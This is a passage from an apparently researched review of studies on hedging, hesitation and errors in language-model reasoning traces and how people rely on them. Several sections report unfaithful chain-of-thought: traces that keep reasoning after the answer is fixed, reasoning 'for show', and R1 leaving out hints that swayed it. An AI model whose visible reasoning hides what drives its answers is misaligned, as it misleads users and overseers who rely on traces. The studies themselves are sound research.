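Models can also make errors without hesitating. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 traces in which small models attempted problems that larger models handled much better. Of the steps it identified as clearly wrong, 94.6% were "overconfident", meaning that the model had given a very high probability to nearly every word, compared with only 38.1% of all steps. Users don't see these probabilities, but text generated with such certainty presumably reads smoothly. The false comparison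 in the coat example, which had no hedge, is the same general kind of error.

Yet Zhao and colleagues also used several hesitant steps in a row as a signal that a small model was stuck and a larger one should take over. Both smooth text and persistent hesitation can accompany problems; for example, a model may make a mistake fluently and then hesitate in the steps that follow from it.

### When errors rise but hedging does not

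Hedges can mark the weaker steps in a reasoning trace without showing how weak the unhedged steps are. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* after distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical explanations from a DeepSeek model and tested it on 1,273 exam questions. Its accuracy with a majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.4%.

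After training, the share of reasoning steps that another language model judged wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The judge saw each step with the question and the correct answer, but without the rest of the trace. Hedged steps were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, both before and after training. But the overall rate of hedging barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42, so the traces would have looked about as cautious to a reader as they did before training.

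If two in every five steps carried a hedge, in line with that overall rate, then hedged steps from the original model were wrong about 45% of the time, and unhedged steps from the new model about 41%. A reader who had learned to check the hedged steps and trust the others would now be trusting steps nearly as likely to be wrong as the ones they used to check.

The exact error rates may be inaccurate, because language models are unreliable judges of single steps. Zhao and colleagues found that a larger model rejected between 50% and 81% of a small model's steps on three problems that the small model had solved. But Jiang and colleagues used the same judge before and after training, and the error rate also rose by between 8 and 20 points with every other judge they tried. A clinical expert who assessed 150 steps without knowing which model had produced them found error rates of 27% before training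 and 41% after.

The errors probably increased because grading an exam answer checks little of the reasoning behind it. Training can teach a model to pick the right letter more often and to write like an expert without anything verifying each claim it makes about symptoms or mechanisms. Errors did not increase on a set of school science questions with short explanations closely tied to the answer. This kind of failure is therefore most worrying in fields such as medicine, where a reader may want the explanation as much as the answer.

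### Hesitation after the answer is settled

A reader who sees "wait" in a model's reasoning may conclude that the model's answer could still change at that point. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and the probability the model assigned to it.

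The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary. When a model was made to answer after it, the answer was almost always the same as its final one. Depending on the test, a Gemma model reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of what a user of these models would read therefore came after the answer had settled.

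The researchers then counted sentences that began with words such as "wait", "but" or "check". These were about as common after the boundary as before it, with no consistent difference across the three models. A reader therefore can't use these words to tell whether the answer might still change.

The model sometimes really did change its answer before the boundary. If the researchers interrupted it at the right moment, it would often give a different answer with considerable confidence, which it later dropped. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's traces were more than twice as long when they contained such a temporary answer. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to pass through the same temporary answers, which suggests that these were hypotheses prompted by the problem rather than random noise.

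To test whether the later text mattered, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the runs with earlier changes also lacked the later text, where the model might have corrected the errors. The later text did have some effect, since the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs when half of the later numbers were wrong.

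The boundary is where the model reaches its final answer, which may be wrong. The study also left out traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. On those easier questions, the model may have its answer before the visible reasoning begins. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) gives an example from DeepSeek's R1. It used a probe, a small program trained to predict the model's answer from its internal activity. The probe predicted the same answer throughout, with over 90% confidence from the start, even though the trace went through all four options three times.

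In another of its examples, a question about Python, the probe's prediction did change along with the text when the trace turned to a difference between two versions of the language. Scalena and colleagues write that *Reasoning Theater* found that how much models reasoned for show depended on task difficulty, whereas in their own tests it depended more on the model family.

### Confidence the model states along the way

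Traces also contain direct statements of confidence, which can be just as hard to interpret. Marjanović and colleagues show R1's trace for a problem about a robe that needs two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The trace begins with a remark that the model is not very confident with this kind of problem. R1 then reaches the right answer, three bolts, and checks it several times with "wait", "hold on" and "alternatively". After these checks, which never change the answer, the trace describes the model as confident.

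R1 rechecked even steps it had just declared sound, whereas people generally recheck a step because they still doubt it. Marjanović and colleagues therefore concluded that R1's statements of confidence did not faithfully track its progress. They also suggest that its human-sounding style may come partly from the examples DeepSeek chose for training, in which case "I'm not super confident" could be mostly a learned way of starting.

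Repetition may still carry some information about whether an answer is right, because R1 repeated itself more on harder mathematics problems, where errors are presumably more common. In one trace about seating eight people at a round table, the model reached the correct answer, 720, then later got 240 and then 480. A reader who assumed each new figure corrected the last would have given up the right answer for a wrong one.

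### Reading a reversal as a change of mind

Hesitation in a trace can help predict whether an answer is right without faithfully reflecting how the model reached it. A trace that contains "wait" ten times may be more likely to end in a wrong answer because models write this way on hard problems, even if the answer was not in doubt at any of those ten points. A trace could also record every change of answer accurately and still not help a reader decide which answers to accept, if changes were equally common on the way to right and wrong answers.

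For this reason, evidence that traces are unfaithful doesn't contradict SELFDOUBT's results, but it limits what a reader can infer from any particular reversal. In the coat example, the text changes €56 to €57.60 and gives a reason, which is better evidence of a revision than a "wait" followed by the same figure. However, only an interruption of the kind Scalena and colleagues used could show whether the model would have answered €56 at that point, and someone reading the trace can't run that test.

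The stated reasons may also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles, adding hints to some of them. The model mentioned a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but a helpful one in fewer than 2%. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often when the hint was helpful, so helpful hints affected its reasoning even though its traces rarely mentioned them.

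In those puzzles, a trace with little rechecking could have been a sign of a right answer, but the reader would have thought the model found the puzzle easy when it had been given a hint. If the next puzzle came without a hint, the reader would expect too much of the model.

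## Stated uncertainty

A hedge can make people trust every answer less without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. To help, it has to appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones, or prompt readers to check the answer against something else. Experiments with language models have found that hedges can help in both ways, but also that a badly placed hedge can reduce trust in right answers more than in wrong ones.

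### Uncertainty displays in cars and robots

Well before chatbots became common, automation researchers held that operators need to know about a system's uncertainty. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which has three levels of information about an automated agent. An operator should know what the agent is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts, including how uncertain that prediction is.

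In two driving-simulator studies, displays of the car's uncertainty made drivers safer but had opposite effects on trust, so average trust was a poor guide to whether the displays worked. Helldin and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers a seven-bar display of how certain the car was that it could drive itself. These drivers took over faster when they had to and could spend longer on other tasks, but they trusted the car less than drivers without the display. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, drivers who saw an uncertainty symbol also coped better when the automation failed, with more time left before a collision, but they trusted the car more than drivers who did not see the symbol.

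When researchers ask about trust also matters. Discussing robots that report their confidence, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that a questionnaire at the end of a session hides changes in trust during it. According to a report on a related project in the grants database Grantome, feedback on a robot's status could improve operators' trust but increased their workload. The project also found that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation, though this is not a good reason to keep them uninformed.

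Studies of software that advises people have also had mixed results. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a 2011 study by Lim and Dey in which showing high uncertainty about a model's inputs significantly lowered people's confidence and trust in the system. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that showing a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when people could also see how accurate the model had been.

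### How strongly people react to the words

Small changes in wording can have very large effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that followed each of a long list of phrases, including these:

| Words before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
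| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss for that reason. People almost never relied on answers with "I'm not sure", even though 36% of the hedged answers in Sadi and colleagues' tests were right.

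Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether wording that expresses confidence or doubt affects people's confidence in a model's answers, even when it doesn't match the probability the model gave them. A total of 301 Americans estimated how likely it was that answers from three models were right. In one experiment, the researchers had the models include "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in their answers, regardless of that probability. For all three models, people gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident.

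Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge at the start of a long explanation may therefore lower confidence, and the text after it may raise it again.

People shown the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

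Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those ratings, people's estimates followed accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant used a system whose hedges consistently matched its confidence, but it suggests that accurate hedges could help even people who know little about the subject.

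Other results are harder to interpret as better judgement. Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with simulated help from a language model. A medium level of stated uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than a high or low level, regardless of how accurate the help was. The better performance suggests that moderate doubt was useful, perhaps because players considered the suggestions instead of accepting them automatically. But if the same tone raises trust in both accurate and inaccurate help, the increase isn't a response to accuracy.

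People may also trust an uncertain system less but use it more. *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* ("Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction", 2025) reports an online experiment in which 547 people talked to a language model about disputed scientific topics. When the model expressed high uncertainty, people trusted the content and its source less, but their conversations were longer and had more turns. The researchers took the longer conversations as a sign that people wanted more information.

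### When a hedge leads people to check

A hedge can help people even when it doesn't indicate whether the answer is right, if it prompts them to look for more information. The clearest evidence comes from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong, and participants could use any other source.

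One group saw the answers without hedges. Two others saw hedges on half of the answers, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was correct, and participants with no other source should have ignored it.

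Participants nevertheless answered 72.8% of the questions correctly with first-person hedges in the mix, compared with 63.9% without hedges. The 67.9% for impersonal hedges was not significantly better than having none. Participants agreed with the AI less often when it used first-person hedges (74.8% against 80.9%), and an exploratory analysis suggests that they became better at rejecting its wrong answers:

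| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

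The questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who was correct when the AI was wrong had rejected its answer. In the first-person group, a hedge reduced acceptance of the AI's right answers by 3 points and of its wrong answers by 8, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 36 points to 41.

Participants couldn't have used the hedge to tell which answers to reject, so the improvement most likely came from checking. In the first-person group, they said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They were also less likely to say they had based their final answer on the AI's when it was hedged. A hedge that prompts people to check a better source can improve their judgement even if it appears at random, although they will waste time checking right answers. Checking was unusually worthwhile in this experiment because half of the AI's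 answers were wrong.

First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. Participants who saw these hedges were correct on 75.7% of questions with hedged answers and 73.6% of those with unhedged ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are about 10 points higher than in the group that never saw a hedge.

Participants' beliefs about whether the system was competent and honest hardly differed between the groups, but their willingness to use it did. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges.

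Attribution theory may explain this. People may take "I'm not sure" as a sign that the system is weak, and "it's not clear" as a sign that the subject is difficult. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

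Participants who saw no AI answers still did best, with 74.2% correct, so even the better kind of hedge did not make this poor system worth consulting. Microsoft's design guidance includes the study's first-person hedges as an example. Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises companies to test them with their own users.

Hedges should help more when they appear where the model is likely to be wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared vehicles using a language model that was right on one task and wrong on the next. Some saw highlighting that indicated the model's confidence. Among people whose first question was already complete, only 2 of 19 without highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question on each task. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it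 was wrong. These groups are small, but the extra checking occurred mostly when the answer was wrong.

Knowing that an answer is doubtful is not much use to people who can only replace it with a guess. In part of their study, Steyvers and colleagues had participants answer multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants judge whether the model was right but did not improve their own answers. Most of them knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

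### The same hedge in different places

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested the effect of hedge placement by using the same wording on different sets of messages. They cite Kim and colleagues' experiment as evidence that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, although accuracy in that experiment rose by 9 points with first-person hedges. But Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment shows how hedging can fail when people have no independent way to check.

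In the puzzle, a person called the Helper can see a target pattern of four pieces. An AI system called the Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, but can't see the target. The Helper might ask for the pink spiral without knowing that the Worker has two, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. The Worker chooses a piece, places it and sends a message, which often just repeats the Helper's description. The Helper can't see the board, so a wrong choice may go unnoticed.

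The researchers showed 210 adults in the UK recorded games between people and an AI Worker. Participants read each conversation up to one of the Worker's messages. Taking the Helper's point of view, they rated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then said whether they would proceed, undo the move, ask the Worker to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

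Each participant saw one of five versions:

- **Generic:** the Worker's original message, with the board hidden.
- **Described:** the original message and a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed.
- **Hedged:** the same as Described, with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves. The researchers chose these moves because they knew the correct pieces.
- **Self-hedged:** the same as Described, with the same hedge on moves where the model's own uncertainty was above a set level.
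- **Visible board:** the original message, with the board on view.

Only about 36% of the moves were right, so participants had good reason to be cautious. They accepted the following shares of right and wrong moves:

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Described | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
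| Self-hedged | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

The original messages barely helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description let them compare the piece they wanted with the piece the Worker had placed. They then accepted wrong moves 21 percentage points less often, without becoming warier of right ones.

Both hedged versions used the same descriptions as the Described version, so Described is the fair comparison for them. When the researchers chose where to place the hedges, acceptance of wrong moves fell by another 20.7 points and acceptance of right moves by 4.9, so discrimination rose by about 16 points. When the model's uncertainty determined the placement, acceptance of wrong moves fell by only 6.9 points and acceptance of right moves by 18.5, so discrimination fell by about 11 points.

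The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm. Participants accepted fewer wrong moves in the Hedged version, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Discrimination was lower in the Self-hedged version, but this could have been due to chance. The two hedged versions did clearly differ from each other, with a 27-point gap in discrimination.

### Why the same words helped and harmed

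The hedges sounded equally doubtful in both versions. On hedged wrong moves, participants rated the Worker's apparent confidence at about 35 out of 100, compared with 86 when they saw only the description. The versions differed in how reliably a hedge indicated an error. In one, the researchers hedged 36 wrong moves and no right ones, so a hedge always meant an error, although participants didn't know that. In the other, hedges were based on the model's uncertainty and appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones.

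Sixty-nine percent of the self-hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so a hedge should have made little difference to a reader's estimate of the chance of error. The odds of error rose only from about 1.8 for all moves to 2.2 for hedged ones, which gives a diagnostic value of about 1.25.

The effect of each kind of placement is clearer when the moves are separated. The first figure in each pair shows how often participants accepted those same moves in the Described version:

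| Type of move | Described → Hedged | Described → Self-hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | No such moves | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The largest change in the table is for correct moves that the model's uncertainty marked as doubtful. Participants who saw only the description accepted 87% of them, more than any other type, presumably because the description clearly matched the instruction. With a hedge, acceptance fell to 49%. People relied on a weak signal from the model over good evidence that they could assess themselves. Because there were only 13 of these moves and the researchers didn't test this change separately, its exact size is uncertain.

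Hedging some errors can also affect how often people accept the unhedged ones. In the Self-hedged version, acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%, and participants also rated the moves as more likely to be right. They may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance, since the Worker had expressed doubt elsewhere. In the Hedged version, however, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because the hedges made people more careful in general. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges may have had a similar effect on unhedged answers. These results don't establish whether a rise or a fall is more likely.

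### What the model was unsure about

To decide where the self-hedges should go, the researchers asked the model separately for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the one the Helper wanted. They then calculated the entropy, a measure of how widely the model had spread its belief:

*entropy = −sum of (probability × natural logarithm of probability)*

Entropy is 0 if one piece has all the probability and about 3.18 if all 24 are equally likely. The rule added a hedge when entropy was above 1.34, just below its value for four equally likely pieces.

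Two invented cases show how this can go wrong. Suppose the model gives the right piece a probability of 40% and each of six others 10%. The entropy is 1.75, so the message includes a hedge even though the model will choose the right piece. Now suppose the model gives the wrong pink spiral 90% and the right one 10%. The entropy is 0.33, so the message presents the wrong choice without a hedge.

In further tests, the researchers found this weakness in all three OpenAI models they examined. The model's uncertainty reflected vague instructions much better than it reflected confusion between similar pieces. When the researchers made the Helper's instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77% and entropy more than doubled. When they added similar-looking pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy barely changed. The model often moved most of its belief to a lookalike instead of dividing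 it between the lookalike and the correct piece.

Newer models may do somewhat better. The researchers calculated what would happen if each model hedged whenever its entropy was above its median. With the puzzle shown as images, GPT-4.1 would hedge 57% of its wrong moves and 46% of its right ones, a diagnostic value of 1.2. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 68% and 41%, a value of 1.7, though it would still hedge many right moves.

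Without such a rule, the models almost never hedged, and they asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions when they saw the pieces as images. GPT-5 asked most often, on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece and 11% of those where the Worker had chosen the right one. When the models were given text descriptions of the pieces instead, GPT-5's rate of asking no longer differed reliably between the two kinds of turn. Unlike "I'm not sure," a clarifying question shows the Helper what information the Worker needs.

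### Judging recorded moves

Participants judged recorded moves and could not change what happened next. In a live game, someone who doubts a right move can ask the Worker to confirm it and then continue, which takes one extra message. Poelitz and colleagues counted such a request as not accepting the move, the same as undoing it. In the Self-hedged version, participants chose to undo 17% of all moves, and to ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction on 29%. In a live game, they might therefore have kept some of the right moves they did not accept.

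The Hedged version also shows what hedges could achieve if a system knew which of its moves were wrong. No product can know this in advance, and one that did would presumably correct the mistake instead of hedging. The result is best read as a measure of how much people could gain from more accurate hedges, while the Self-hedged version is closer to what a company could build.

Participants who saw the Generic messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones, yet they rated the interaction as smoothest, at 4.08 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 for the Hedged version and 3.00 with the board visible. A company that chose between these designs by asking users how smooth the interaction felt would choose the Generic version over a more useful one.

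### Showing several answers or marking uncertain words

A system can also reveal uncertainty by showing several answers to the same question. Language models choose words partly at random, so repeated attempts can differ. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people one answer from GPT-4 and, separately, sets of ten. Their questionnaire ratings of trust and workload did not differ significantly between the two, which is unsurprising with so few participants.

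In interviews, some participants said they had compared the answers and taken agreement between them as a sign of reliability. One said that disagreement would reduce their trust. The researchers intended variation to signal uncertainty, but the same participant also thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew, whether or not all the facts were true.

Agreement among answers can also mislead readers. One question described three women, Keira, Clarissa and Olive, and asked which of them has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The correct answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira.

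The reasoning in those answers offered better clues. One answer first named Keira, then explained that her brother must be younger and concluded that Clarissa had the elder brother. Comparing several answers helps most when the model's mistakes vary between attempts. If the model tends to repeat the same mistake, people need to read the reasons as well as count the answers.

*U-Lens* (2026) points out that when a long response contains hedges, readers have to work out which uncertain parts matter for their task and what to do about them, often with little time. The placement of hedges also matters. In the earlier coat example, the only hedge would have led readers to check a correct step.

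A display could instead mark the words or claims that are uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which tested uncertainty displays on 192 people answering difficult medical questions, describes the effect of this level of detail on users as poorly understood. Marking a few doubtful words could show readers where to check, but it could also make the rest of the answer seem reliable. The absence of a hedge may have reassured people in a similar way in the puzzle experiment.

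## Mistakes visible in the reasoning

A false step isn't marked by its wording the way a hedge is. Readers can miss errors and object to sound steps. Experiments on visible mistakes therefore need to measure which steps readers thought were wrong as well as which steps actually were.

### Errors planted in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people in the United States to assess an AI model's moral judgement. Each person saw one picture with a short description, step-by-step reasoning, and a verdict on whether the behaviour in the scene was acceptable. The 400 scenes came from a collection where people had already labelled the behaviour. Each scene had two versions, one for each verdict, so half of the verdicts contradicted the label.

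The researchers had a language model write clean reasoning, checked it, and then planted one of three kinds of error in some of it:

- **Omission:** they removed a step on which the verdict depended.
- **Contradiction:** they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with the rest of the reasoning.
- **Hallucination:** they added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

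| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust was lower with every kind of error, and lowest with the two kinds that people spotted most often. Most people missed the omissions, which reduced trust less than half as much as the other errors did.

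Omissions are hard to spot because they leave no incorrect statement for the reader to notice. People also skip obvious steps when they explain things to each other, and readers fill them in without thinking. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have treated the missing steps this way, so a few of these "errors" may have been reasonable shortcuts. But omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning the researchers examined from six AI models, so people may most often encounter the kind of mistake they are worst at finding.

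Language models had similar trouble checking the reasoning. When the researchers asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it found 31% of the omissions. When they also defined the three kinds of error, it found 79% without raising more false alarms. When they told it to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the reasoning that had none. People might also find more omissions if they knew to look for them, but the researchers didn't test this.

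Ordinary users probably notice fewer mistakes than these participants did, since nobody asks them to look for errors. They may also have little practice at finding them. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), general users have no established way to check reasoning for errors, because products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps.

### Objections to clean reasoning

Since 15.5% of people reported an error in clean reasoning, some of those who flagged flawed reasoning would presumably have flagged it anyway. Compared with clean reasoning, an omission raised the share of people who reported an error by only 24 percentage points, a contradiction by 54 and a hallucination by 51. Even these additional people may not have found the planted error, because they only had to answer yes or no.

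The results are quite different when separated by verdict. A verdict is "right" if it matched the label, which reflects what most annotators thought rather than a moral fact.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
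| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

When the verdict was wrong, more than a quarter of people objected to reasoning that the researchers had checked and found free of mistakes. They probably disliked the conclusion and assumed that the reasoning behind it was faulty. This isn't foolish, because someone who is sure that a conclusion is false can infer that the argument for it has a fault without being able to point to it.

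A wrong verdict mostly made people readier to report errors, with little sign that it helped them tell flawed reasoning from clean. When the verdict was wrong, 82% of people flagged contradictions, compared with 55% when it was right, but they also flagged clean reasoning more often. Relative to clean reasoning, a contradiction raised reports of an error by 55 percentage points when the verdict was wrong and by 51 when it was right. For omissions, the increases were 21 and 27 points.

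The verdict also affected trust more than the reasoning did. People trusted a system that reached the right verdict with invented details (3.02) more than one that reached the wrong verdict with clean reasoning (1.97).

### The cost of noticing

Among people who saw flawed reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who did not. Trust in clean reasoning was 3.23. Noticing or missing the error may not fully explain these differences, because the researchers controlled only which reasoning each person saw, not who noticed the error. The people who noticed it may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their trust.

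One such difference is the share of wrong verdicts, which lower trust whether or not people notice an error in the reasoning. If the groups were of equal size, wrong verdicts made up about 60% of the cases where people flagged flawed reasoning and 36% of the cases where they did not. We estimate that this difference would produce about 0.4 points of the observed 1.1-point gap in trust, even if noticing an error had no effect.

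Other differences are harder to estimate. Suspicious people may both report more errors and give lower ratings. The order of the questions may also have mattered, since someone who has just told a researcher that the reasoning is wrong may give a lower trust rating to seem consistent.

The comparison also doesn't rule out that a missed error lowers trust. People who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, and about 64% of them had seen a correct verdict. Error-free reasoning with the same mix of correct and incorrect verdicts would have averaged about 3.6. The people who missed an error may have found the flawed reasoning less convincing without being able to say why.

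To measure the effect of noticing an error, researchers would have to show everyone the same flawed reasoning and point out the error to a random half. Park and colleagues didn't do this, so the 1.1-point gap shows that people who report errors trust the system less, but not how much of that is due to the error.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Hedged versions used words such as "may" and "seems", and confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "without doubt". The tone did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

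| Tone | Reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

Confident wording significantly reduced how often people reported errors, but the differences in trust could easily be due to chance. The percentages seem to include reasoning without errors, because reports of errors averaged about 58% for flawed reasoning alone. Some of the drop may therefore be in false alarms. But the effect was strongest for omissions, so people probably overlooked more real errors when the wording was confident.

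A trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this, since trust was the same with neutral and confident wording.

### A false step beside a right answer

Moral verdicts are open to dispute, so these results are worth comparing with results on questions of fact. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people six factual questions, each with an AI answer and a step-by-step rationale. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI correctly answered that it is not.

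In the sound version of the rationale, Miami is in Florida, which doesn't border the Pacific. The flawed version starts with the claim that Miami is in California, followed by the claim that it is on the Atlantic and therefore not on the West Coast. The answer is still right, but a reader who knows any American geography can easily see that the first claim is wrong.

People accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. The answers came from a fact-checking dataset and all seem to have been correct, so the flawed rationales led people to reject more correct answers. Trust also fell on a five-point scale, from 4.09 to 3.81 for the information and from 3.87 to 3.64 for the system as a whole.

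These losses are fairly small for such blatant mistakes. The researchers avoided questions that needed specialist knowledge, so many participants probably knew roughly where Miami is and could accept the answer without relying on the rationale. On a harder question, a mistake in the rationale could reduce trust more because readers would have less other information to judge the answer by, but they would also be less likely to notice the mistake. The study asked participants whether each rationale seemed correct but did not report how many noticed the errors.

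People accepted 96% of answers when the rationale ended with a statement that the model was certain of its reasoning, 91% when there was no statement about confidence, and 84% when it ended with a statement that the model was hesitant. The hesitant statement therefore lowered acceptance by 7 points compared with no statement, almost as much as a false step, which lowered it by 8. It had this effect even though the statements contained no information about whether the reasoning was sound, since everyone saw each kind once with a correct rationale and once with a flawed one.

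Park and colleagues found no such effect of tone on trust. This may be because each participant saw only one tone, conveyed by words scattered through the reasoning. Sun and colleagues put an explicit statement at the end and showed each person all the versions, which made the contrast easy to notice.

Sun and colleagues also write that an incorrect rationale reduced trust significantly more than showing no rationale. Their experiment can't support this, because every participant had access to a rationale for every answer, although some had to press a button to see it. The claim may be true, but testing it requires a group that sees only the answers, like the one in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

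In written comments, participants said they used the rationales to check the AI's logic and find where bad information had come from. Some became warier when the rationale didn't match the answer, even if the answer seemed right. One wrote that they would not trust an answer if any step looked wrong. Overall, though, participants accepted about six in every seven answers that had a flawed rationale.

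### A contradiction beside a wrong answer

The research group that tested first-person hedges later ran an experiment that did include bare answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI system called Theta got half the questions wrong. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

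The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations, and three of the 12 for wrong answers turned out to contradict themselves, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. One of the three supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

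| What came with the wrong answer | Share of people who accepted it |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 73.2% |
| A consistent explanation | 83.3% |
| A contradictory explanation | 69.7% |

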